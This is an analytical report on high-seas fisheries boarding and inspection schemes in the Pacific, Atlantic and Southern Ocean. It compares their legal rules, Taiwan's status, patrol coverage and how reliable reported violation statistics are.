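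In March 2025, the WCPFC launched an online system for tracking boardings. According to a WCPFC help page, the inspecting state can record its intention to board, the boarding itself and the final report, or note that it cancelled the boarding or that the master refused. It can also record an "interrogation", in which officers question the crew by radio without going aboard. When a report contains an alleged violation, the system automatically opens a case for the flag state to investigate.

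After notice of a serious violation, the flag state has the same choice as under the Fish Stocks Agreement, and the same three working days to respond. Lesser violations also go to the flag state, but without the three-day limit. When a member asks the flag state to investigate, Article 25 of the Convention gives it up to two months to report on its progress, but sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

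Unlike the Fish Stocks Agreement, the WCPFC treats refusing a boarding without a valid safety reason, sexually harassing or assaulting an inspector, and deliberately disabling the vessel's satellite tracker as serious violations. It is more lenient on quotas and prohibited species. Under the Agreement, fishing without a quota or after the quota has run out is always serious, whereas the WCPFC requires a "significant" violation of the limit. The WCPFC also treats keeping a prohibited species as serious only if the crew did it intentionally, which may be hard to prove in a four-hour inspection.

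A master who refuses a boarding must explain why, and the inspecting state passes the explanation to the flag state and the Commission. The flag state then has the same duties as under the Fish Stocks Agreement.

The procedures also bar inspectors from discriminating between countries' fleets. Inspectors should take into account past inspections, observers on board and the flag state's own patrols. But they may give priority to vessels from members that send no patrol ships to the area, to large tuna vessels and to vessels with a record of violations. One fleet could therefore be boarded far more often than another without any breach of the rules. If governments disagree about how to apply the procedures, they can ask a panel of five representatives acceptable to both sides for non-binding advice.

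To make inspections more uniform, the Commission adopted five voluntary guides in December 2025. They cover DNA sampling, estimating the weight of the catch, calibrating measuring tools, checking gear meant to keep seabirds and other animals off the hooks, and taking photographs and video as evidence. Australia, which led the work, shared the guides with SPRFMO in 2026 and referred to a 2024 paper by China for background. The guides could make it harder for a flag state to dismiss measurements made by an agreed method, and could help a master challenge measurements made any other way.

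### Taiwan and the rule for fishing entities

Because Taiwan could not sign the WCPFC's Convention as a state, the negotiators wrote an annex that lets a fishing entity agree in writing to be bound by the Convention's rules. Taiwan did so in 2004. It takes part in the Commission's decisions and counts as a member, but it is not a "contracting party", the term for states that have joined the Convention itself.

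The boarding procedures allow contracting parties to inspect vessels and require members to accept inspection. Read alone, these two provisions would let contracting parties board Taiwanese vessels without letting Taiwan board anyone else's.

Paragraph 6 of the procedures allows reciprocal boarding by applying the whole scheme between Taiwan and any contracting party that has notified the Commission that it agrees. Once Japan, for example, has sent its notification, Japanese and Taiwanese officers may board each other's vessels.

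As of May 2026, 17 members had told the Commission that they intended to carry out boardings. WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026) appears to list seven of them as having sent the notification about fishing entities: Australia, Canada, the Cook Islands, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. China is not among them, so on the most natural reading, Chinese and Taiwanese patrol ships cannot use the scheme to board each other's fishing vessels. Both governments probably prefer this, since Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and any boarding would raise the question of whose authority the officers were exercising.

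A government that has not sent the notification in paragraph 6 could still argue that it may board Taiwanese vessels, because paragraph 7 requires every member to accept authorised inspectors. But that reading would make the notification largely pointless, at least for those boardings.

The arrangement resolves much of the uncertainty about Taiwan's position under the Fish Stocks Agreement. An American officer who boards a Taiwanese longliner in the western Pacific can rely on Taiwan's written commitment to the WCPFC and on the American notification. SPRFMO has copied the rule, including the notification requirement.

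### The North and South Pacific schemes

The NPFC and SPRFMO manage fisheries for species other than tuna, including squid, saury and several kinds of mackerel. China belongs to both bodies, and Taiwan takes part in both.

The NPFC adopted boarding procedures in 2017, two years after its founding convention took effect, and has since revised them. SPRFMO took longer to adopt its own. Like the WCPFC's, its convention applied Articles 21 and 22 of the Fish Stocks Agreement if members had not agreed on their own rules within three years, so boarding was possible before SPRFMO had detailed procedures. Members agreed on these procedures in February 2023, after more than five years of talks and six months after a confrontation between a US Coast Guard cutter and Chinese squid vessels off Ecuador. The rules took effect on 1 October 2023.

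The table compares the current texts.

| | WCPFC | NPFC (2025) | SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for High Seas Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may inspect** | Contracting parties on the register; Taiwan, where the other country has sent a notification | Contracting parties on the register | Contracting parties on the register; Taiwan, where the other country has sent a notification |
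| **Time limit** | Four hours, unless inspectors find evidence of a serious violation | Same as WCPFC | Same, but inspectors must also have left the vessel by then |
| **Force** | To protect inspectors and where someone obstructs them | Only to protect inspectors | Only to stop a threat of violence |
| **Serious violations** | Include unlicensed fishing, inadequate catch records, closed areas and seasons, banned gear, hiding evidence, refusing boarding and disabling the tracker | Similar list, but failures in record-keeping must be significant; substandard vessel markings also count | Similar list, but failures in record-keeping must be significant |
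| **Deadline for the full report** | Three full working days | Three full working days | Seven full working days |
| **Flag state's duty after a serious finding** | Investigate or authorise the inspecting state to do so; respond within three full working days | Same as WCPFC | Same choice, "without delay", but no fixed number of days |

The rules on force differ most. The WCPFC uses the wording of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which mentions obstruction of inspectors as well as their safety. The NPFC allows force only as far as inspectors need it for their own safety, and does not mention obstruction.

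SPRFMO also repeats the Agreement's wording but adds a footnote that narrows it. Inspectors may take "appropriate compulsory measures" only when someone endangers their safety, or obstructs their work by threatening violence, and only to stop that threat. The footnote closely resembles the statement China made when it signed the Fish Stocks Agreement, and both include the condition that the inspectors' authorisation has been "duly verified".

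The footnote is a compromise, however. Under it, a threat of violence is enough, whereas China's statement required that the threat both endanger the inspectors and obstruct their work. SPRFMO also left out China's exemption for the vessel and for non-violent crew.

If a crew peacefully blocked the way to a locked hold, WCPFC inspectors could argue that they had a right to cut the lock. NPFC and SPRFMO inspectors could not make that argument and would have to report the obstruction, which is a serious violation under all three schemes, and leave the flag state to deal with the master.

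SPRFMO also sets looser deadlines. Its procedures give the inspecting state more than twice as long to send the report, and they require the flag state to respond to a serious violation "without delay" rather than within three days. The three-day limit should still apply between parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement, because that treaty sets it unless a regional body chooses another period, and "without delay" does not specify one. But China has not joined the Agreement, so it has no fixed deadline for responding when inspectors report a serious violation by one of its squid vessels in the South Pacific.

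The NPFC is stricter about vessel markings. Its registration rules treat any failure to meet the international marking standard as serious. Faded or undersized lettering could count as a serious violation in the North Pacific, while inspectors in the western Pacific would need evidence that someone had falsified the markings or hidden them on purpose. Comparisons of the number of serious violations found under each scheme have to allow for such differences.

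SPRFMO's boarding scheme expressly covers vessels from cooperating non-members, countries that stay outside a regional body but promise to follow its rules. The WCPFC's boarding procedures mention only members. But its cooperating non-members also promise to comply with its measures, and inspectors have boarded vessels from Panama, Liberia, Ecuador and El Salvador, which all have that status for 2026.

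None of the three schemes covers vessels from countries that have made no commitment to the regional body. If inspectors come across such a vessel, they can warn the master, report the sighting and ask the master or the flag state for permission to board.

### The older Atlantic and Antarctic schemes

In the Northwest Atlantic, inspectors still work under the system that NAFO inherited from ICNAF and tightened after the *Estai* affair. The Northeast Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), whose members include the EU, Norway, Iceland, Russia and the United Kingdom, adopted a similar scheme in 1998. States accept inspection by joining either body, so here too the right to board does not depend on the Fish Stocks Agreement.

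The two Atlantic schemes mostly deal with trawlers, and an inspector may have to wait for the crew to haul the net before checking the mesh and the catch. Both schemes allow for this wait in their time limits on inspections. They also require members with many vessels in the area to contribute to inspections, whereas the Pacific schemes let each government decide whether to contribute.

NAFO and NEAFC require more of the flag state after a serious violation than the Pacific bodies do. The flag state's own authorised inspector must examine the vessel within 72 hours, and in some cases the flag state must order the vessel to port. Under the Pacific schemes, the flag state can meet its first deadline by sending a message. Getting an inspector on board is easier in the Atlantic, where the fishing grounds are closer to the members' coasts and patrol ships are often nearby.

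CCAMLR, the commission that manages krill, toothfish and other marine life in the Southern Ocean, adopted its inspection system in 1988, seven years before the Fish Stocks Agreement. Brazil's delegate recommended this system as the model during the talks in New York. Members appoint inspectors from among their own nationals, who can board any member's fishing vessel in the area. If inspectors find evidence of a violation, the flag state must take steps to prosecute and, if necessary, impose penalties. It must inform the commission within 14 days of starting proceedings, but there is no deadline for starting them.

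### The Atlantic tuna talks

ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, has had a joint inspection scheme since 1975. It also has newer schemes for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean and for swordfish in the Mediterranean. Since 2021, it has been discussing a modern scheme for all its high-seas fisheries. Canada and the EU, which were on opposite sides of the *Estai* dispute, are now jointly sponsoring the proposal.

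Canada and the European Union's *Working document on a high seas boarding and inspection scheme (HSBI)* (2025) compares drafts from 2022 and 2023 and lists the outstanding objections. It attributes most of the objections to "some" members, so it is unclear which governments have held up the scheme.

Some members wanted to include vessels they suspected of illegal fishing, even if the vessels came from countries outside ICCAT. Canada and the EU replied that other regional bodies do not do this and that it might not be legal. The draft instead tells inspectors to ask the flag state for permission, as in the Pacific. The sponsors have the stronger argument, since a treaty among ICCAT's members cannot take away a non-member's right to refuse boarding.

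Other members worried that masters might not speak any of ICCAT's three official languages, English, French and Spanish. The sponsors pointed to the WCPFC's questionnaire, and suggested interpreters and translation technology. Members also asked what kinds of ship would carry out inspections, since some countries use a fisheries agency and others a coast guard. The draft would require every inspector to remain under the control of the government that authorised them, whatever ship they came from.

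The concern about who would take part may be harder to settle. Some members have asked for concrete ways to help set priorities and carry out inspections, which suggests they fear that a few countries with large patrol fleets would inspect everyone else. Canada and the EU have proposed a joint operational plan and exchanges of inspectors, but these would not provide patrol ships to countries that cannot afford them.

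The 2023 draft would also let any two members agree that the scheme does not apply between them, although this clause was still in square brackets, meaning that members had not finally agreed on it. Unlike Article 21(15) of the Fish Stocks Agreement, the clause does not require an effective alternative to boarding. If several members with large fleets exempted one another, many of the vessels the scheme was meant to cover could go uninspected.

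Taiwan could also fall outside the scheme, because the drafts cover the vessels of contracting parties and Taiwan has taken part in ICCAT as a cooperating fishing entity. The members would need a provision like the WCPFC's paragraph 6 to include Taiwan's large Atlantic longline fleet.

Supporters argue that a scheme would be worth having despite these problems. A paper presented to ICCAT in 2024 argued that regular reviews would let members adapt the scheme as they gained experience. The paper also said that the Law of the Sea Convention codifies such boarding, but the convention only allows states to authorize it through other treaties.

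At a 2025 meeting, ICCAT's members broadly supported resuming the talks. Canada and the EU proposed to work on the details the next year and aimed for adoption at the commission's 2026 annual meeting.

### The Indian Ocean and the eastern Pacific

In the Indian Ocean, whether inspectors can board a vessel under a regional scheme depends on what it is fishing for. The Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement (SIOFA), which covers bottom fish and other non-tuna species, has a boarding scheme. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) did not have one as of 2025.

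The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna in the eastern Pacific, was in the same position. Before the commission's 103rd meeting in 2025, the EU IUU Fishing Coalition, a group of environmental organisations that campaigns against illegal fishing, urged IATTC members to adopt a scheme. The coalition argued that boarding was crucial to making sure vessels followed the rules, and cited the schemes of NAFO, CCAMLR, the WCPFC, SPRFMO and SIOFA as precedents.

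The gap affects a part of the South Pacific where the areas of the IATTC and the WCPFC overlap. The WCPFC has agreed that vessels from Ecuador, El Salvador and Panama will follow the IATTC's rules when they fish there. Presumably the WCPFC's boarding scheme then doesn't apply to them, although it may still apply to other vessels in the same waters.

Even without a regional scheme, parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement can board one another's tuna vessels under Articles 21 and 22. An American patrol ship could therefore inspect a Panamanian, Spanish or Japanese tuna vessel in the eastern Pacific. It could not inspect a Mexican or Chinese vessel under these articles, because neither country has joined the Agreement. A new regional scheme would therefore affect members outside the Agreement most, since they would have to accept routine boardings of their tuna vessels in the eastern Pacific for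 the first time.

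## How often are vessels boarded, and by whom?

In the western and central Pacific, inspectors boarded about 4% of the vessels that fished in 2024. In the South Pacific they boarded none in the year to September 2025, while in the Northwest Atlantic they made about three inspections for every fishing vessel in 2024. Most countries in the fisheries bodies that manage these waters never send a patrol ship. France and the United States have made about three quarters of all inspections under the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) since 2008. China registered 26 patrol ships with the WCPFC in 2024 but had no recorded inspections there by mid-2026, although it does inspect vessels in the North Pacific.

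### Boardings, reports and vessels

WCPFC counted 169 high-seas boardings and inspections in 2018 and 157 in 2019. The number fell to 36 in 2020 because of the pandemic and had recovered to 134 by 2025.

These figures count events, not all of which are boardings. Sometimes officers only question the crew by radio, and sometimes they visit the same vessel twice. WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections* (2026), a summary on the commission's website, gives 134 events for 2025 but only 99 different vessels, without explaining the difference. A breakdown of that year's inspection reports by country adds up to 102, so repeat visits seem to explain only about three of the 35 extra events. The others may be radio interrogations, or boardings for which no full report had arrived.

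The commission has also revised its annual totals. A year earlier, WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspection (HSBI) Scheme* (2025) gave totals of 123 for 2018 and 112 for 2019. The newer figures are nearly 40% higher, and the commission does not explain the change. Both editions show a collapse in 2020 and then a recovery to somewhat below the 2018 level, but mixing their figures would distort comparisons between years.

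### The chance of an inspection

Counting vessels measures coverage better than counting events. WCPFC lists how many vessels from each country fished in its area each year and how many of them inspectors checked. In 2024, inspectors checked 84 of the 2,098 vessels that fished there, or 4.0%. The number that fished in 2025 was not yet available when the commission compiled the list, so the last column below has no percentages.

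| Flag | Vessels that fished, 2024 | Vessels inspected, 2024 | Share | Vessels inspected, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 498 | 35 | 7.0% | 38 |
| Japan | 381 | 1 | 0.26% | 13 |
| China | 358 | 33 | 9.2% | 29 |
| Philippines | 255 | 6 | 2.4% | 0 |
| United States | 159 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| South Korea | 146 | 2 | 1.4% | 12 |
| Panama | 79 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Vanuatu | 56 | 4 | 7.1% | 3 |
| All flags | 2,098 | 84 | 4.0% | 99 |

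Chinese and Taiwanese vessels made up 41% of the fleet in 2024 but 81% of the vessels inspected. The number of Japanese vessels inspected rose from one to 13 in a year, so one year's rate for a country is a poor guide to the next year's. American vessels have been inspected only three times under the scheme since 2008, although American officers can also board them under American law.

The percentages probably understate the chance that a vessel working on the high seas will be boarded. The WCPFC's area includes its members' exclusive economic zones, where the boarding scheme does not apply, and many of the 2,098 vessels may have fished only in those zones. The commission's table does not list these vessels separately. If much of Japan's fleet stays in home waters, that would explain part of its low boarding rate.

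If a longliner has a 7% chance of being inspected each year, about the Taiwanese rate, and each year is independent, it has about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of going ten years without an inspection. If half the fleet never leaves national waters, an average of 7% means 14% for the other half, and only about 22% of those vessels (0.86¹⁰) would go ten years without an inspection.

The chance of being boarded also varies among high-seas vessels, because patrols return to the same grounds and pick out vessels that look suspicious. For a given average number of boardings per year, this unevenness means more vessels are never boarded. The 48% figure therefore illustrates how thin coverage is, but it is not a forecast for any actual longliner.

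### The North Pacific

NPFC (2026) counted 66 inspections in 2025, up from 53 in 2024 and 24 in 2023. Officers boarded the vessel in 65 cases and interviewed one crew by radio because the weather was too rough to board. Vessels from the six fishing members spent 39,772 days fishing in 2025, so there was about one inspection for every 600 fishing days.

Fifty-three of the 66 inspections (80%) were of Chinese vessels. China had 46% of the active vessels, but its crews did 81% of the fishing, measured in days. A complaint that patrols single out the Chinese fleet would therefore have much more support from vessel numbers than from fishing days. Fishing days seem the fairer measure, since a vessel that fishes all season gives a patrol ship many more chances to meet it.

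The NPFC says that inspectors reached almost 11% of active vessels, but its own data give a higher rate. Its table lists 386 active vessels. Two vessels were inspected twice, so the 66 inspections covered 64 vessels, or about 17% of that total. Leaving out the eight carriers (ships that collect other vessels' catch) and one research vessel still gives about 15%. A rate of 11% would require roughly 600 active vessels. The NPFC may have used a longer list, such as all vessels with permission to fish, but it does not say so.

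Nine of these inspections in 2025 were of members' own vessels, and six of China's ten inspections were of Chinese vessels. That leaves 57 inspections in which one country's officers checked another country's vessel.

### The Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and the South Pacific

Inspections are far more frequent in the Northwest Atlantic than in the North Pacific. NAFO's *Annual Fisheries and Compliance Review 2025* (2025) records 115 inspections at sea in 2024. That year, 38 vessels fished in the area for a total of 3,463 days, so there was about one inspection for every 30 fishing days. This is twenty times the North Pacific rate, and it means a vessel can expect to be inspected on most trips.

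Canada made 70 of the inspections, the European Union 40 and the United States five. Canadian officers inspected EU vessels 53 times, the same pairing as in the 1995 arrest of the *Estai*. The EU's total includes 23 inspections of vessels from its own member states. Without them the rate would still be very high, at one inspection for every 38 fishing days.

The figures for 2025 were not final when NAFO's control committee met in May 2026. The EU complained at that meeting that some inspection reports had reached the organisation's website almost a year after the inspection (NAFO, 2026).

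No comparable recent count seems to be public for the Northeast Atlantic. NEAFC's 43rd annual meeting was the first in the organisation's history without a compliance report.

In the Southern Ocean, inspectors made 24 inspections at sea and 124 in port during the 2024/25 season, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC-2025)* (2025). Chile made 11 of the inspections at sea. One of its naval ships inspected a vessel in January, and another inspected ten foreign vessels in April and May.

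SPRFMO's *Implementation Report* (2026) records no boardings in the South Pacific between October 2024 and September 2025, the second year of its boarding scheme, although four members had registered to carry them out. There were many vessels to inspect. Mongabay's *The squid rush in the South Pacific is forcing regulators to act* (2026) reported that more than 500 squid vessels, almost all of them Chinese, worked in SPRFMO's waters in 2025, up from 14 in 2000.

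SPRFMO's members made 148 inspections in port, 123 of them in Chile. Port inspection is much cheaper than boarding at sea because the vessel comes to the inspector. It also lets officers weigh the catch as it is unloaded. But it covers foreign vessels only if they call at another member's port, and inspectors there cannot see whether the crew used their bird-scaring lines at sea.

### Who sends the patrol ships

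The governments with the most registered ships do not always inspect the most. The WCPFC figures below cover inspections from 2008 to the first part of 2026.

| Member | Registered patrol ships, May 2026 | Inspections since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 606 |
| France | 12 | 516 |
| New Zealand | 9 | 173 |
| Australia | 54 | 77 |
| Canada | 5 | 66 |
| Cook Islands | 1 | 35 |
| Japan | 6 | 20 |
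| South Korea | 2 | 14 |
| Taiwan | 20 | 3 |
| China | 26 | 0 |
| Seven other Pacific island members | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 239 | 1,510 |

France has made more than six times as many inspections as Australia with less than a quarter as many registered ships. Geography probably helps, since the participating French authorities have bases in French Polynesia and New Caledonia, close to the longline grounds. Registering a ship costs a government almost nothing and carries no commitment, so the number of registered ships is a poor guide to how many inspections a country will make.

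Because so few governments carry out inspections, the total can fall sharply when one of them stops, as happened in the North Pacific. The United States made 33 of the 36 inspections there in 2019 and 32 of 36 in 2021. In 2022 it made none, and the total dropped to nine, all by Japan. The United States resumed inspections in 2024, making 17, but made none in 2025, even though it still had 27 ships on the NPFC's register. The NPFC does not give a reason.

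The second American absence had less effect because other members had started to take part. Canada made 23 inspections in 2025, Japan 15, Russia 13, China ten and South Korea five. Russia and South Korea had never inspected under the scheme before.

### Has China started to inspect?

China's registration with the WCPFC in 2024 attracted attention because its coast guard would work in the same waters as American patrols and Taiwanese fishing vessels. In June 2025, Reuters' *China demonstrates coast guard capability to Pacific nations* quoted Pacific fisheries officials who expected Chinese patrols to begin soon. But Rhea Moss-Christian, the WCPFC's executive director, told Reuters that the commission had received no notice of any Chinese inspection. The commission's July 2026 figures still show no inspections by China.

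Reuters also wrote that inspectors need the flag state's permission for each boarding, but the WCPFC's procedures only require them to notify it.

Taiwanese vessels made up 24% of those that fished in 2024. China's patrols probably could not use the scheme to board them, because China has not sent the notification about fishing entities. Allan Rahari, director of fisheries operations at the Forum Fisheries Agency, which runs enforcement for a group of Pacific island countries, told Reuters that a Chinese attempt to board a Taiwanese vessel could be "very complicated" diplomatically.

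China began inspecting vessels in the North Pacific in 2021, with one inspection that year, and had made 25 by the end of 2025. The pace seems to have picked up since then. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard completes 45-day fisheries patrol in North Pacific* (2026) reported in September that two coast guard ships had recorded 95 fishing vessels from various countries and boarded 20 of them, twice as many as China inspected in all of 2025. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was relaying a coast guard statement that does not give the number of Chinese vessels among the 20.

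China has the ships, trained officers and several seasons of practice, so its absence from the western Pacific seems to be a choice. It may be staying away because of Taiwan, or because its patrols would sail among American, French and Australian ships. Rahari said China's main consideration was to enter "without stepping on other partners toes".

### Distance, weather and ship time

None of the fisheries bodies publishes the cost of a boarding, and the closest substitute is NAFO's record of ship time. Six patrol ships spent a total of 349 days in its area in 2024 and made 115 inspections, or about one every three ship-days. China's patrol in the North Pacific averaged 4.5 ship-days per boarding, though its 45 days may include the voyage out and back. An inspection under the Pacific schemes normally takes no more than four hours, so nearly all of this time is spent travelling, searching and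 waiting.

At NAFO's rate of about three ship-days per inspection, inspecting each of the 2,098 vessels that fished in the WCPFC's area in 2024 once would take about 6,300 ship-days. That would require 17 patrol ships on station every day of the year, not counting trips to port for fuel and fresh crews. The true number would be higher, because Pacific longliners are more spread out than NAFO's vessels, which gather on a few fishing banks. Members have 239 ships on the register, but these also have to guard the members' own coasts, and many are probably too small to spend weeks at sea.

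Distance matters most in the South Pacific. Mongabay puts SPRFMO's area at 59 million square kilometres. A patrol ship steaming at 15 knots would need eleven or twelve days to cross a square that size, and few ships can stay out long enough to make the trip worthwhile. Reuters reported that the large Chinese ship Pacific ministers toured in 2025 can go 60 days or 18,500 kilometres without resupply. Most of the region's island states have no comparable ship.

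Bad weather can prevent inspections even after a ship has made the voyage, because inspectors usually have to cross open water in a small boat and climb the side of a moving vessel. In the 2024/25 season, Argentina sent CCAMLR inspectors south on an icebreaker, but extreme weather kept them from boarding any vessels. They instead questioned four crews by radio and checked the answers against CCAMLR's records. CCAMLR noted that the United Kingdom has since offered to work with other members on rules for such inspections. Questioning a crew by radio is safe and costs little, but it doesn't allow officers to look inside the hold.

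All 2025 inspections in the North Pacific took place between May and October, which roughly matches the fishing season. Coverage is heavy in the Northwest Atlantic, but NAFO still counted 119 days in 2024 with no patrol ship in the area.

Governments can get more use out of their ships by sharing them. National Fisherman's *Shark finning, endangered species found in high seas boardings* describes a Canadian patrol in the North Pacific that carried a Japanese fishery officer for the second year, and a Japanese ship whose inspection team included a Canadian officer for the first time. These exchanges spread training and authority among more countries but do not add days at sea.

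### How patrols choose their targets

Because ship time is scarce, inspectors now try to choose which vessels to board before leaving port themselves. They have two main sources of tracking data: the positions that fishing vessels report through mandatory satellite transmitters, and the identity and position signals that many ships broadcast by radio to avoid collisions, which satellites can also pick up. Analysts look for suspicious behavior, such as loitering beside another vessel at night, slowing to fishing speed near a closed area, or disappearing from the tracking data for several days.

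WCPFC says the pandemic sped up the shift to remote monitoring because some governments could not board vessels. Its members now use Starboard Maritime Intelligence and Global Fishing Watch, two platforms that combine tracking data with other satellite information. The commission describes boarding as increasingly a way to check suspicions raised by the data.

Four of the five members that inspected vessels in the North Pacific in 2025 asked the NPFC for vessel tracking data to plan their patrols. That year the NPFC also launched a map of transshipments, the transfers of catch from fishing vessels to carriers at sea. The map became more useful in April 2026, when members had to start reporting all transshipments online.

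Aircraft find vessels that tracking misses, including those whose crews have switched off their trackers. Three members flew 47 patrols over the NPFC's area in 2025. National Fisherman reported that flights from Hokkaido during the Canadian patrol surveyed 344 fishing vessels. That is several times as many as all the NPFC's inspectors boarded in 2025. In 350 hours of flying in 2024, Canadian aircraft made 869 sightings of vessels in NAFO's area.

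Better targeting makes the coverage rates harder to interpret. If analysts can identify the riskiest tenth of a fleet, a patrol that boards 4% of all vessels may reach a large share of the high-risk ones, while a crew with an ordinary-looking track may face a much lower chance of inspection than average. Some violations also leave no trace in the tracking data. A longliner that keeps protected sharks or records only half its catch can follow the same course as one that complies with the rules. Patrols that chose vessels only from satellite data would rarely catch these violations, which is a good reason to keep some boardings random.

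## What do boardings find, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Inspectors have reported an alleged violation in about 43% of boardings in the western and central Pacific since 2008, and in about 35% of those in the North Pacific since 2018. Few of these violations were plain cases of fishing beyond a limit, while faulty vessel markings and poor catch records were much more common. The rates also depend heavily on which country inspects. Under the western Pacific scheme, Canadian and Australian officers report a violation in about three in four boardings, American officers in fewer than one in three, and Korean officers have never reported one. The figures are therefore a fair guide to the kinds of faults on board, but they are unreliable for judging how many vessels break the rules or whether compliance is improving.

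### The totals

The WCPFC gives outcomes for 1,510 inspections between 2008 and the first part of 2026. Inspectors noted no violation in 859 of them (57%), an alleged violation in 518 (34%) and a serious one in 133 (9%). Longliners account for 1,421 of these inspections, so the totals are weak evidence about other types of vessel. Inspectors have boarded only 31 purse seiners, which encircle whole schools of tuna with a net, and reported violations on eight.

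The NPFC counts 228 inspections from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 79 found at least one alleged violation, including 24 that found a serious one. Those 79 inspections produced 134 alleged violations, because a single boarding can find several.

All of these are allegations, which the flag state may confirm or reject. Patrols also choose which vessels to board, often because something looked suspicious, so violations may be more common among boarded vessels than in the fleet as a whole. But inspectors also miss some violations and don't always report the ones they notice.

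Suppose 60% of boarded vessels are breaking some rule, and inspectors notice the breach on 80% of those and formally report 90% of what they notice. They will then report violations on 43% of boardings (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), which happens to be the WCPFC's average. A second team that boards equally non-compliant vessels and is just as observant, but reports only 65% of what it notices, will report violations on 31%. Anyone who sees only the two percentages might conclude that the second team had boarded a more compliant fleet.

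### Markings, logbooks and sharks

The NPFC publishes the more useful breakdown. The table groups its 134 alleged violations by subject.

| Subject | Alleged violations, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|
| Vessel markings and registration details | 45 |
| Missing, incomplete or false records of catches and transshipments | 29 |
| Refusing or obstructing an inspection | 14 |
| Keeping prohibited species, or removing sharks' fins | 9 |
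| Satellite trackers missing, silent or not tamperproof | 9 |
| Fishing without a licence, or no licence on board | 6 |
| Exceeding a catch limit, or fishing after a closure | 5 |
| Pollution | 5 |
| Other | 12 |

Marking violations make up a third of the total, and many are trivial. All five in 2025 concerned painting specifications, such as the width of the letters in the vessel's radio call sign. But markings matter to enforcement, because aircraft crews need to read a vessel's number to report it. When Canada patrolled the western Pacific scheme's waters in 2024, its officers found 12 vessels with suspected marking faults, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Summary of Collaborative High Seas Boarding and Inspection (HSBI) and Aerial Surveillance* (2025). The most common were a missing identification number on the deck or roof, and fishing gear covering the number.

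Only five of the 134 violations were direct breaches of a catch limit or a closure. But the 29 faulty records also affect catch limits, because a regional body can't tell when a quota has run out if crews don't count the fish. Together, these two groups make up about a quarter of the violations.

Even false records vary widely. In several 2025 cases, crews froze small mackerel in the same trays as small sardines and recorded the whole tray as sardine. The transshipment records then allegedly overstated sardines and understated mackerel. In other cases, crews wrote down "squid" without the species, or left out salmon they had caught and released. Unrecorded mackerel could matter if many vessels do the same, because scientists use catch records to judge the state of the stock. One mixed tray can also breach the rules on mackerel, sardines and transshipment at once, so a single practice can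 be counted as three violations.

On tuna longliners, the problems more often involve animals the crew was not supposed to catch. In 2024 Canadian inspectors documented suspected breaches of the shark rules on at least seven vessels, including large quantities of fins that were not attached to carcasses. The rules on attached fins exist to prevent shark finning, which means cutting off the valuable fins and discarding the rest of the shark. The same patrols found evidence that two vessels had killed dolphins or whales on purpose, but the WCPFC's rule at the time didn't cover what they had done. The commission has since strengthened the rule, so the same act could now be counted as a violation.

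The statistics omit some findings. The WCPFC secretariat lists problems that inspecting governments reported to it in 2025 and 2026 but that may not lead to a case. Crews rarely used tori lines, the streamers that scare birds away from baited hooks, and their lines often did not meet the standard. Some vessels had no de-hookers, the tools for freeing turtles. Others had no incinerator and suspiciously little rubbish on board. Inspectors also reported poor labour conditions, catch reports that did not match what the crew said about sharks, and suspected under-reported catches.

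The last of these is the most worrying for catch limits, but the secretariat does not say how often it came up. An inspector can prove that a de-hooker is missing by looking for it, but proving that a crew caught more fish than it recorded is much harder. Violation counts therefore probably overrepresent violations that are easy to prove.

These are not mostly unauthorised vessels. Every tuna vessel that Canada encountered in the WCPFC's waters in 2024 was on the commission's list of authorised vessels.

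### Different inspectors, different results

The next table shows how often each inspecting member has reported violations under the WCPFC's scheme since 2008.

| Inspecting member | Inspections | With any alleged violation | With a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 66 | 77% | 20% |
| Australia | 77 | 77% | 14% |
| Japan | 20 | 65% | 0% |
| New Zealand | 173 | 60% | 4% |
| France | 516 | 43% | 2% |
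| Cook Islands | 35 | 31% | 0% |
| United States | 606 | 31% | 15% |
| South Korea | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Taiwan | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The gap between Australia and the United States is far too large to be luck, given how many inspections each has made. Part of it may come from differences in the vessels they board, but such differences don't explain the Canadian figure. Canada has boarded only Taiwanese and Japanese vessels under this scheme, and Taiwanese vessels have a fairly high violation rate across all inspectors, at 51%. Even at that rate on every boarding, Canadian officers would have reported violations about 34 times, rather than the 51 times they did.

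France and the United States differ most in how often they class violations as serious. American inspectors reported serious violations in about half of the inspections where they found any violation, and French inspectors in only 4%. Both use the same list of serious violations. American patrols may meet worse offenders, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, so the two services probably apply the list differently.

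South Korea's officers have reported no violations in 14 inspections, which is less surprising given the vessels they boarded. These came only from Fiji, Japan, Panama and South Korea itself. Other countries' inspectors have reported violations on fewer than one in ten of the Korean vessels they boarded. If most of the 14 inspections were of Korean vessels, finding no violations would be quite likely.

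The same caution applies to rankings of flag states, because a fleet's record depends partly on which country's patrol ships work near it. Taiwanese vessels account for 43% of all WCPFC inspections but 65% of those with a serious finding, while Chinese vessels account for 31% and 14%. American officers, who use the "serious" label freely, carried out 15 of the 38 inspections of Taiwanese vessels in 2025.

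### The North Pacific in 2025

The sharpest contrast between inspecting states was in the North Pacific in the 2025 season. Canadian and Japanese inspectors reported violations in ten of their 38 inspections, or 26%, while Chinese, Korean and Russian inspectors reported none in 28.

If each of those 28 inspections had independently had the same 26% chance of a finding, the probability of finding nothing would be (28/38)²⁸, or about 2 in 10,000. This overstates the case a little, because the 26% is itself an estimate from only 38 inspections. If the ten inspections with findings were instead drawn at random from all 66, the probability that all ten would be among Canada's and Japan's would be about 2 in 1,000.

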